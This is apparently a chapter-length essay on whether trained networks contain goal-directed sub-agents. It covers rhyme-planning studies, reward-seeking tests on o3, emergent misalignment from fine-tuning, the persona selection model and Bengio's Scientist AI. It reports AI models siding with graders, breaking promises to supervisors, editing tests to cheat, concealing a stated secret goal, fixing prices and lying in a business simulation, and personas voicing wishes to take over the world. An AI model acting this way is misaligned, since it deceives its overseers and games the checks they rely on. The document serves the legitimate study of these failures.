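Training does not always produce even this much. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) analyses a very simple one-layer transformer. The network learns to perform gradient descent on the sequence if the data meet a certain condition, but otherwise it generally learns to do something else. The analysis doesn't cover larger networks.

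### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one word fragment at a time, but the second line of a rhyming couplet has to end with a particular sound. The model could write most of the line and then look for a rhyme, or it could choose the rhyme first and write the line to fit it.

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme word before writing the line that ends with it. Patterns of activation for possible rhyme words were present at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead. They also inserted the pattern for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. One poem began with moonlight and originally went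 on to a peaceful night, but after the researchers inserted "rabbit", the model wrote that the moonlight fell on the path of a lone white rabbit.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a chat model, so it was probably trained with rewards as well as on prediction, and results from it don't isolate what training on prediction alone produces.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same kind of planning in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and the signal grew stronger with size. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, but in every other model the change had almost no effect. Those models kept relying on the last word of the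 first line.

The patching experiments used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is rough (confidence interval 48% to 78%), but the difference between Gemma and the other models is still clear. The experiment also shows the danger of relying on probes. If Ma and Rui had stopped after the first test, they might have credited several models with a plan at the line break that they weren't using.

*What's the plan?* (Maar and colleagues, 2026) reports that editing activations can change the upcoming rhyme in many models, and can also change the answer a model is preparing to a question. Ma and Rui describe its results as similar to their own. In most open models of up to 30 billion parameters, edits worked at the last word of the first line, not at the line break.

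A model can represent which rhyme is needed without planning the line. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if the same internal representation influences both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a model about to write "accountant" writes "an" instead of "a", and removing its representation of "accountant" changes its output. With couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large models seldom planned far ahead.

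Claude 3.5 Haiku's rewritten lines seem to pass this test, since changing the last word also changed the words before it. But the plan covers only one line of verse, and the experiments provide no evidence that the model chose a rhyme for its effect on a reader.

### Goals that people supply

Other researchers have tested goal-directedness by observing what language models do. A model may fail at a task because it lacks a necessary skill or because it does not use a skill it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt and colleagues, 2025) measures how far models use the abilities they have. For example, a model might compare hotel prices accurately when that is its only task, but book the second hotel it finds when asked to plan the cheapest possible holiday. That failure would not come from an inability to compare prices.

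Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much better at long tasks. The researchers also set the goals, so even a perfect score would only have meant that a model pursued an assigned goal.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers changed an agent's surroundings without making its task harder. The agent still performed well, and it could also reach an intermediate goal on the way to the main one. But irrelevant cues that resembled a goal affected its behaviour. Someone who saw the agent head for such a cue might mistake the distraction for a hidden aim.

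A persistent hidden aim should cause the same kind of failure again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by running models repeatedly on the same tasks and dividing their errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which differs from run to run. With squared errors, the measure is:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 10. One model always answers 14, so its bias is 4, its variance is 0 and its incoherence is 0. Another answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. It is right on average, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 16 and its incoherence is 1. Both have an average squared error of 16, but only the first is wrong in a consistent direction.

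Hägele and colleagues found that, across all the tasks and frontier models they measured, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. This is evidence against the idea that models typically fail at long tasks by steadily pursuing the wrong goal. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less so in others.

It is weaker evidence about rare failures. A model could make mostly random errors and still respond in the same harmful way whenever a particular opportunity arose, and the random errors would dominate the average. Consistent errors don't prove that a model has a goal either, since a thermometer that always reads four degrees too high is consistently wrong without having one.

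### Siding with the grader

Reward training can also teach a model to aim for whatever earns reward from its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that aims to do what they want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two kinds of model apart.

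The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded single quotation marks in code, while users preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies were then given ordinary programming tasks. If each copy tended to use the style that its documents said the grader liked, the original model tended to follow the grader's preferences over the users'.

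The documents described what graders and users preferred but never how an AI behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Højmark and colleagues could have put the same information in a prompt, but models sometimes recognised such prompts as tests and chose the answer they expected the testers to want.

The researchers measured the difference between the copies as follows:

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂

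R₁ is how often a style appears when the grader prefers it and the other party doesn't, and R₂ is how often it appears when the preferences are reversed. The logit of R, log(R / (1 − R)), keeps differences visible when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. A positive Δ means that the model's style matches the grader's preference more often than the other party's.

The study applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The documents put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, increased in all three comparisons as training went on. The results changed much less when the documents put two of the other parties in conflict with each other.

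In a further test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool it needed to complete its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Δ |
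|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The experiment resembles Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent. The researchers changed what the model believed its actions would cause, and the late version acted very differently as a result. A fixed habit of honesty, or of finishing every task, would not have produced this change. A second test, in which the model could complete its task by falsifying a report, showed a similar pattern.

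Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but it did less well on a model trained to please users. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests for their code when Redwood Research trained them with rewards. On short programming tasks, one measure of siding with the grader was 33 percentage points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the trained version. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

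Some evidence also comes from models' internal representations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents training environments differently depending on how easy they are to cheat. Editing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training.

The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents could also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. The researchers had to adjust the method many times before it worked reliably, so if it found nothing in a new model, the method might be the reason. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from a schemer.

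### What the planning is for

The five questions for a candidate sub-agent give different answers in these cases.

| Network and training | Does it search? | What does its objective refer to? | Does it persist? | Can it affect outputs? | Does it adapt when blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess network, trained to predict a search program's choices | It looks ahead and seems to compare some lines | Winning the position on the board | No, it starts afresh with each position | Yes, but later layers can override it | Often takes another line |
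| Sokoban network, trained with rewards | Yes, on the 2025 account | Boxes and targets on the grid | Until the level ends | Yes, and editing the plan redirects play | Yes, it drops blocked routes |
| Transformer predicting a sequence | Yes, if the hypothesis is right | Fit to the items seen so far | Until the sequence ends | Yes, through its predictions | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing couplets, a chat model | It has several candidate rhymes, but nobody has shown a search | The end of the line | For one line | Yes | Yes, it writes toward another rhyme |
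| Open language models writing couplets | Not shown | The end of the line | For one line | Yes, though only Gemma-3-27B uses a plan at the line break | Not tested |
| Language models given a goal | Not examined | The goal in the prompt | During the task | Yes | One agent coped with changed surroundings |
| Frontier models on long tasks | Not examined | The assigned task | Failures become less consistent over time | Yes | Not tested |
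| Late version of o3, trained with rewards | Not examined | The grader's approval | Across the tasks tested | Yes | It changes course when its beliefs about the grader change |

The chess and Sokoban networks use planning to do the tasks they were trained on. The Sokoban network's path channels store directions for squares on a grid, so they can't represent a plan to distract the researcher or copy the network to another computer.

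The late version of o3 has an objective beyond completing the task. A program runs equally well with single or double quotation marks, so the model's preference for the grader's style serves only to win the grader's approval. A model with this approval as a goal could in principle gain it by interfering with the grader instead of doing better work. Højmark and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't test for it. They also measured only behaviour, so they can't tell whether the model searches for ways to win approval or relies on many learned habits about graders.

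Both o3 and the Sokoban network were trained to earn rewards, and people would expect such training to produce something like goals. The chess network and the sequence predictors are better evidence about systems without goals, because they were trained only to predict accurately. They planned or optimised only within what they were predicting. But the chess network learned to look ahead because the moves it had to predict came from a search. A language model trained only on text might learn to plan for a similar reason, since many of the writers whose text it predicts were planning.

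## Language models that imitate agents

Hubinger and colleagues thought that training was more likely to produce a mesa-optimiser if the task involved people. People often choose between options by comparing results, so a system that reasons about people has to reason about optimisation, and could probably use the same machinery to do its own optimising. Predicting a person's decision might even require running a process similar to human judgement, with its own motives for choosing one option over another. This can also apply to tasks that don't seem to be about people. For example, programmers write code for a purpose, and a model that infers the purpose can better predict the next line.

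Andreas (2022) claimed in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models sometimes form rough representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote a text. The paper also claimed that these representations affect what the model writes next, much as people's intentions affect what they write.

Andreas illustrated both claims with an imaginary encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A. Another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without indicating who wrote them.

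A language model can predict text better by working out what type of author wrote it. Suppose that A and B are equally large sets of statements that don't overlap, and that an article opens with five statements from A. An A-type author always opens this way, a B-type author never does, and an author who believes everything does so in one article out of 32. If the three types are equally common, the probability that the author is A-type is 32/33, or about 97%, and the next statement will almost certainly come from A too.

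A probe could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the trained network's activations early in an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it wrote A-type text 89% of the time.

Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. They found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. The neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review's rating was good or bad, although the network had never seen any ratings. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value controlled whether the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. The experiment shows that training on prediction alone can produce a representation of a writer's attitude that affects what the network writes, although an opinion of a product is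 much simpler than a plan.

### The predictor and its characters

The encyclopaedia network can only write like one type of author or another. Its articles contradict one another, so it is not an agent with beliefs. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, makes a similar distinction for large language models, calling the predictor a simulator and the things it produces simulacra. The laws of physics govern a politician as well as a falling rock, without having the politician's ambitions. Similarly, one predictor can write both a smuggler and the border guard who catches him without having either character's goals.

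According to Janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis", a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, up to the limit of its own abilities. These agents are usually short-lived. A character can disappear when the scene changes, and the predictor will write a villain's downfall if the story seems to be heading that way.

Gwern remarked that people who use a language model for long enough start to think of it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus objected that such an agent would be expected to try to make text easier to predict and to prevent people from shutting it down. Training on prediction does not reward a network for doing either, because its outputs never change the recorded text. Janus therefore preferred to think of the model as playing roles without an underlying agent that cares about playing them.

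Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, also proposed in 2023 that people think of chatbots as playing roles. People could then use words such as "believes" and "wants" to describe the character a chatbot plays without applying them to the network.

Janus's argument assumes that training has produced a network that only predicts. The essay leaves open whether an optimiser with a different objective could form inside such a network. The argument is also weaker for chat models that have had reward training.

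### When a character is more than a description

A character simulated by a language model counts as a sub-agent only if some process selects its words or actions because of their expected outcomes. A history book can describe a general who wants to capture a bridge, but it contains no such process, so nothing in the book is trying to capture the bridge.

A predictor continuing a tenant's emails about a disputed bill might write "I refuse to pay" just because such emails often contain the phrase. To test whether the emails depend on their expected effects, someone could add to the text that the landlord ignores threats but always answers tenants who quote the lease. It would be evidence of such dependence if the simulated tenant started quoting the lease, and tried something else with a landlord who responded to different things. The test has to allow for the character's limitations, since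 a good predictor would make a stubborn tenant keep threatening.

A stated goal is much weaker evidence. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a test in which they started Anthropic's Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a passage about not revealing "my secret goal of" and let the model continue. It added "making paperclips" and thoughts about hiding this, then gave the user an ordinary answer. They thought it extremely implausible that training had encouraged this goal, and more likely that the model had borrowed it from stories about AI. The model had no opportunity to obtain any paperclips, so the reply doesn't show whether the character it was playing would have acted on the goal.

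A process can be goal-directed even when the outcomes it pursues are imaginary. Suppose a language model writes a story in which a tenant emails a landlord. If the emails depend on how the fictional landlord would respond, the process that writes them is already goal-directed, but it affects only the story. A scaffold that sent the emails to a real landlord would let the same process influence the real world.

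### Does an imitator share the goal?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave imitation as an example of how an AI could act without being goal-directed. Critics replied that an AI imitating a person must handle situations in which nobody has seen that person act. If the person is pursuing a goal, the AI apparently has to do the same sort of calculation to predict the next action, which would make it goal-directed too. One critic asked whether people should worry that a network imitating Hitler would try to take over the world.

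Shah thought borrowed goals were different. If an assistant pursues X because its user does, and changes to Y when the user does, it is directed less at X than at whatever the user wants. It might gather money because the user would, but it would have no reason of its own to gather more or to protect itself from being switched off.

A critic pointed out that a network trained while the user was pursuing X would probably keep pursuing X after the user switched to Y. Shah agreed and explained that the example assumed an imitator that kept learning from the user. A language model with frozen parameters can follow a change of goal only if the change appears in its context.

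Another participant noticed a difference between a person and their imitator that doesn't depend on continued learning. A person who becomes more capable gets better at achieving their own goals, while a more capable imitator should only get better at imitating that person.

Shah was mostly describing the imitator as a whole, and the critics were describing a calculation inside it, so both could be right. If predicting a person requires a calculation that selects actions for their results, the imitator contains a goal-directed process, even if the goal was originally the person's. But the critics haven't shown that prediction always requires such a calculation. A network could often predict what people will do from habits they share.

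### A neutral predictor

Supporters of a position called goal agnosticism accept that a neutral predictor can produce agents. They call a system goal-agnostic if it meets two conditions:

1. Nobody can usefully describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world.
2. If someone picks a sample of its behaviour at random, there is a negligible chance of finding a powerful optimiser that resists correction.

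A calculator meets both conditions, even when it is part of a larger machine that pursues a goal. Supporters think that most language models trained only to predict varied text come close to meeting them. A prompt can make such a model produce an agent that doesn't meet the conditions, but this doesn't change the model's own properties. Supporters are less sure about models that developers have also trained with human feedback.

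This is a reasonable description of the host, but we can infer little from it about how dangerous the host's characters could be. Suppose only one prompt in a billion produces a powerful and uncooperative character. The second condition would hold, because someone who chose prompts at random would almost never see that character, but someone who knew the prompt could produce it every time.

### Changing the character by training

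A prompt sets up a character for one conversation. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, changes the model's parameters, so it can affect every later conversation.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the training examples presented insecure code as educational material, so the flaws alone were not enough to cause it.

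Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with four families of models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score how well aligned each answer was from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
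| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every score substantially. Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so fine-tuning itself probably caused part of their decline.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same kind of change in GPT-4o after training on bad advice in any of eight areas. A model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on good advice in the same areas did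 not have this effect.

Wang and colleagues also trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. Many of the resulting models became broadly misaligned too, even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example. The researchers took this as a sign that training might be activating something the model already represented. One model rewarded for insecure code mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

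### Looking for the character inside the model

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find what had changed. This is a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o and compared how active its features were before and after fine-tuning, using 44 questions likely to elicit misaligned answers. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased the most. They tested each by adding it to the model's activations, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

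One of the strongest features was called "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Marks and colleagues mention that the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the original training text. This supports the idea that fine-tuning makes an existing character more prominent and does not have to build a new one.

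Fine-tuning also weakens the model's usual helpful character. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, the feature whose activity had fallen the most was normally strongest at the start of the assistant's replies. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models and kept their answers coherent. Suppressing such features in the original model often caused little misalignment, so losing the helpful character doesn't seem to be enough to produce a malicious one.

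Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Perhaps a model can learn from a villain's words without changing how its assistant behaves, as long as training doesn't present those words as the assistant's answers.

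### A persona or a pattern in the data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that the model switches to an evil persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they fine-tuned models on insecure code or bad advice and tested them on 822 prompts. Before fine-tuning, they had measured how far the model's activations for each prompt were from the average for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 experiments. For answers given before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

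They also changed the format of the training data but not the content. For example, they rewrote a medical question as a request to complete a program, with the bad advice in the code. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. An activation direction that represented misalignment in one model did not always have the same effect in another. When they took the direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

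Models that were only prompted to act evil did not show the same pattern. Li and colleagues took this as evidence against a complete switch of persona. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the misalignment was broad but uneven, and that activations from before fine-tuning helped predict which questions would produce it.

These results are strong evidence against a single evil character that takes over every conversation, but they are consistent with a character that appears more readily in contexts similar to its training. Just as people behave differently at work and at home, a predictor could learn that a particular character gives bad advice mainly to people who ask for advice.

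Experiments that interfere with persona features during fine-tuning have had mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a persona direction throughout a type of fine-tuning that adjusts relatively few parameters reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%. Removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. But when researchers fine-tuned all the parameters and steered the model away from the persona during training, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. One possible explanation is that training shifted the model further toward the persona to offset the steering, and that this shift remained when the steering stopped.

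### Does all the agency belong to the character?

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic combine these ideas in the persona selection model. In this model, a network first learns to simulate many characters by predicting text. Later training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which answers users. Each answer in the training examples acts as evidence about what kind of character would give it.

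This would explain why training a model to write insecure code no longer causes broad misalignment when the users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, because providing it then suggests obedience rather than malice. It would also explain why a model trained to use archaic names for birds might say that the United States has 38 states, since someone living in the 19th century would naturally use those names and give that number.

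If the model is right, the Assistant is a simulated agent that developers have made the default. Marks and colleagues ask whether all of an AI assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from this character, and describe three main possibilities. The "operating system" view is that the network only runs the characters and has no goals of its own. The "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, is that the network has alien goals and merely plays the Assistant. The intermediate "router" view is that training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between characters.

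A router could create a goal that none of the characters has. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, it might learn to switch characters until one held the user's attention, even if every character was sincere and none cared about engagement. An investigator who studied only the characters would miss this goal, just as someone who studied only a company's employees might miss its pursuit of profit.

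Some behaviour suggests that the network mostly goes on predicting text. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats but left out the usual markers of a conversation. The model treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file instead of writing a poem.

But in another experiment, the Assistant's preferences seemed to affect text that wasn't in its voice. In one example, a user says that a coin flip will decide between a maths problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the user reports the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to continue it. The model wrote the side that led to the maths problem 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it usually favoured the outcome the Assistant preferred, while the network before the later training gave each side a probability of about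 50%.

The coin experiment is evidence that later training can change more than what the Assistant says. Marks and colleagues point out that both main views can explain the result. The network itself may have acquired the preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over into other text the network generates. Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it fully explains their behavior.

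Marks and colleagues think training tends to reuse the characters a network can already simulate, because this is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. But reward training can also produce goal-directed behaviour in networks that have no characters to draw on, such as those trained to play games. As developers do more reward training, the character an assistant plays may explain less of its behaviour.

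### How long a character lasts and what it can affect

A character that comes from a prompt usually disappears with the context, unless a scaffold saves the prompt and uses it again. A character that comes from fine-tuning can return in every new conversation, because the change is in the parameters. Further training can sometimes remove it. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

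A model that passes such a test may still behave badly in other settings. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found emergent misalignment under realistic training conditions. Standard alignment training made their model behave safely in ordinary chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Wang and colleagues mostly tested their models with questions, so their result doesn't rule out a similar problem.

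The character that fine-tuning produces may also be too unstable to pursue a goal for long. Costa and Vicente asked models to play 100 personas and answer the same moral questions ten times as each one. Training on insecure code lowered a measure of how consistently each persona answered by an average of 75%. Training on secure code lowered it by 60%, so most of this decline was not specific to harmful training. But models trained on insecure code were also more likely to switch between very different answers. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 73% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 48% after secure code and 19% before fine-tuning. Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful training makes the Assistant more malicious and also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct.

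Most tests of emergent misalignment grade a model's answers to questions. Advice to rob a bank is harmful, but it doesn't show that the model is trying to cause a robbery. Tests of agents provide better evidence about what a character can do. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which people asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business and maximise its profits. It agreed with competitors to fix prices, and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. People gave the model its profit goal, but it chose these methods itself. To find out whether a malicious character has a goal of its own, researchers could give it similar tools but no goal, block whatever it tried first, and see whether its next attempts led toward the same result.

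## Predictors designed to have no goals

A text predictor can produce characters with goals because people with goals wrote the text it learns from. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to train a predictor that explains what people write instead of continuing it. His design, the Scientist AI, is the most developed attempt to build a powerful system without an unintended agent inside it. He founded the nonprofit LawZero to build the Scientist AI.

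### The 2025 proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, describes a system with two components. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer Y given a question X. It keeps no memory between questions and outputs only probabilities. Of the three pillars of agency, the design limits affordances and tries to remove goal-directedness, but does not limit intelligence.

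Each theory gets a weight, which is higher the better the theory fits the data and falls exponentially with the length of its description. The inference machine averages the theories' answers using these weights. Suppose two equally short theories fit a drug trial equally well, but one implies that the drug would harm 40% of patients with kidney disease and the other implies that it would harm none. The machine's answer would be 20%. Ordinary training could produce a network that relied on the second theory alone and confidently reported no risk.

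Averaging also gives each question only one correct answer, given the data and the initial weights. If several outputs were equally correct, a system could choose between them based on their effects on the world. A real network only approximates the correct probability, but Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring it closer. In the short term, they planned to fine-tune an existing model to check other AIs' actions for danger. The full design would require training a new model from scratch.

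### Separating claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, develops the proposal into a formal argument about the Predictor, the part that estimates probabilities. They want to prevent "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and might not be able to detect from the system's answers. They think current training encourages it in two ways. Learning to continue human text may teach a model to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Rewarding the model for highly rated answers then favours answers for their effect on the raters.

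To reduce imitation, Fornasiere and colleagues would rewrite the training text so that every record is true. A measurement, the output of a computation or a proven theorem can stand as a fact. Almost everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The rewritten record says only that the society stated this in 2025. They imagine the internet filling up with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat the claim, but the Scientist AI would mostly learn about the people making it.

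The Predictor also has to estimate whether claims are true. When a record shows that somebody asserted X, training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. Suppose the Predictor gives a 10% probability that a bridge is closed, and a newspaper reports that it is. If the newspaper would print this report 80% of the time when the bridge was closed and 1% of the time when it was open, the probability rises to about 90%. If the claim instead came from a hoaxer who would post it 20% of the time in either case, the probability would stay at 10%.

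A user can then ask about the bridge in the form reserved for facts, and get the probability that it is closed instead of what a person would probably say about it. The Predictor doesn't need to imitate people to answer, but it could still be used to do so. Bengio and colleagues say that a good enough Predictor could in principle reproduce ordinary text prediction, because someone could ask it how probable each possible next word was. By asking this repeatedly, a developer could use it to write as an angry tenant or a general.

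The 2026 paper says what the rewriting must achieve but doesn't give a finished method. It also assumes that the factual form will keep its meaning in subjects where the training data contains few established facts. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said he couldn't completely rule out that meanings would drift, and suggested testing for it.

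### What training may reward

The second part of the design is consequence invariance, which means that training may not favour one predictor over another because of the actual or expected effects of people using its answers. This applies to the training objective, each update and the choice of which saved version to keep. The training data is fixed before training begins. The Predictor can learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers, but training must not select it for bringing them about.

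Even a reward for accuracy could break this rule. In Bengio's example, training rewards a predictor for making fewer errors after deployment. Biased predictions might then earn more reward if they persuaded engineers to give the predictor more computing power. He would also rule out rewards based on the predictor's own forecasts of such effects, since these could teach it to steer events without any contact with the outside world.

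The formal definition uses pairs of futures that are equally probable under the initial weights. Suppose a fair coin will decide between two futures after training. Someone could swap heads and tails everywhere, both in the world and in the Predictor's answers. The training process is consequence-invariant if it treats the swapped predictor exactly as it treated the original:

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

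Here Qₜ is the predictor after t training steps, σ is the swap, and ν is the probability that training produces a given update. The equation must hold for every swap of this kind. A process that favoured predictors whose answers led to heads would violate it, because after the swap the process would have to favour those whose answers led to tails.

Bengio and colleagues show the limits of this idea with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. A higher published forecast of "up" makes a move up more likely. The swap exchanges each number with its negative. A predictor that the swap leaves unchanged cannot steer the number to 5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard toward −5. It could still steer the number to 0, which the swap also leaves unchanged. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

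They also require this symmetry only of the training process, so a partly trained predictor can favour one outcome by mistake. They say outsiders would find it difficult to test whether a training process meets the requirement.

### A forecast that could cause a bank run

Suppose the Predictor's operators publish its forecast of the probability that a bank will suffer a run this week. If the forecast is below 30%, depositors stay calm and the probability of a run is 5%. If the forecast is 30% or higher, depositors hurry to withdraw their money and the probability of a run is 99%.

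Bengio and colleagues want a published forecast to remain correct after people react to it. They write this condition as:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Here q is the forecast, y is a run on the bank and x is the information in the question. The "do" term means that somebody publishes q. A forecast of 50% doesn't meet the condition, because publishing it would raise the probability of a run to 99%. But 5% and 99% both meet it, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which to publish.

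Rewarding the accuracy of published forecasts would favour the 99% forecast, even though it causes the run. If an event has probability p and the forecast is also p, the average squared error is p × (1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. A predictor trained to reduce this error would learn to publish 99%, because a panic is easier to predict than an ordinary week. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a prediction machine that could drift into steering events in this way.

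Consequence invariance separates the signals that training may use from those it may not.

| Possible training signal | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| How well the Predictor explains records of past bank runs | Yes |
| How well the evidence supports its answer to "what would happen if someone published 99%?" | Yes |
| Whether the bank survived after the forecast | No |
| Whether the published forecast came true | No |
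| Which of two saved versions made fewer errors in use | No |
| Records of this week's events, added to the data for a later training run | Yes, as ordinary evidence |

The last row lets a later predictor learn from a panic without being rewarded for causing one. Developers could still undo this protection by trying several predictors on the public and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often. They would then be selecting for consequences, much as Google may do when it tests changes to Google Maps on drivers.

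Something outside the Predictor still has to choose between 5% and 99%, and the bank's safety depends on that choice. Bengio and colleagues assign it to the scaffold, which must follow a written rule that people can inspect, such as publishing the forecast that leads to less harm. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that ignores consequences and picks the forecast that commits the least about the future. If that means the less certain forecast, the rule would choose 5% here. But if a panic led to a run only 90% of the time, the same rule would choose 90%, which would cause the panic.

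Sometimes no forecast meets the condition. Suppose the central bank will lend the bank money if the forecast probability of a run is 30% or higher. The loan would reduce the actual probability to 5%, and without it the probability is 60%. Any forecast of 30% or more will therefore be too high, and any lower forecast will be too low. The scaffold could then publish 30%, the forecast with the smallest error, or publish nothing.

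Either rule requires the Predictor to answer questions about forecasts that nobody has published. Fornasiere and colleagues describe getting accurate answers to these questions as an open problem.

### The theorem

Before publishing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how much publication would raise the probability of some specified harm, H. It measures the increase in log-odds:

increase = logit Q(H | publish q) − logit Q(H | publish nothing)

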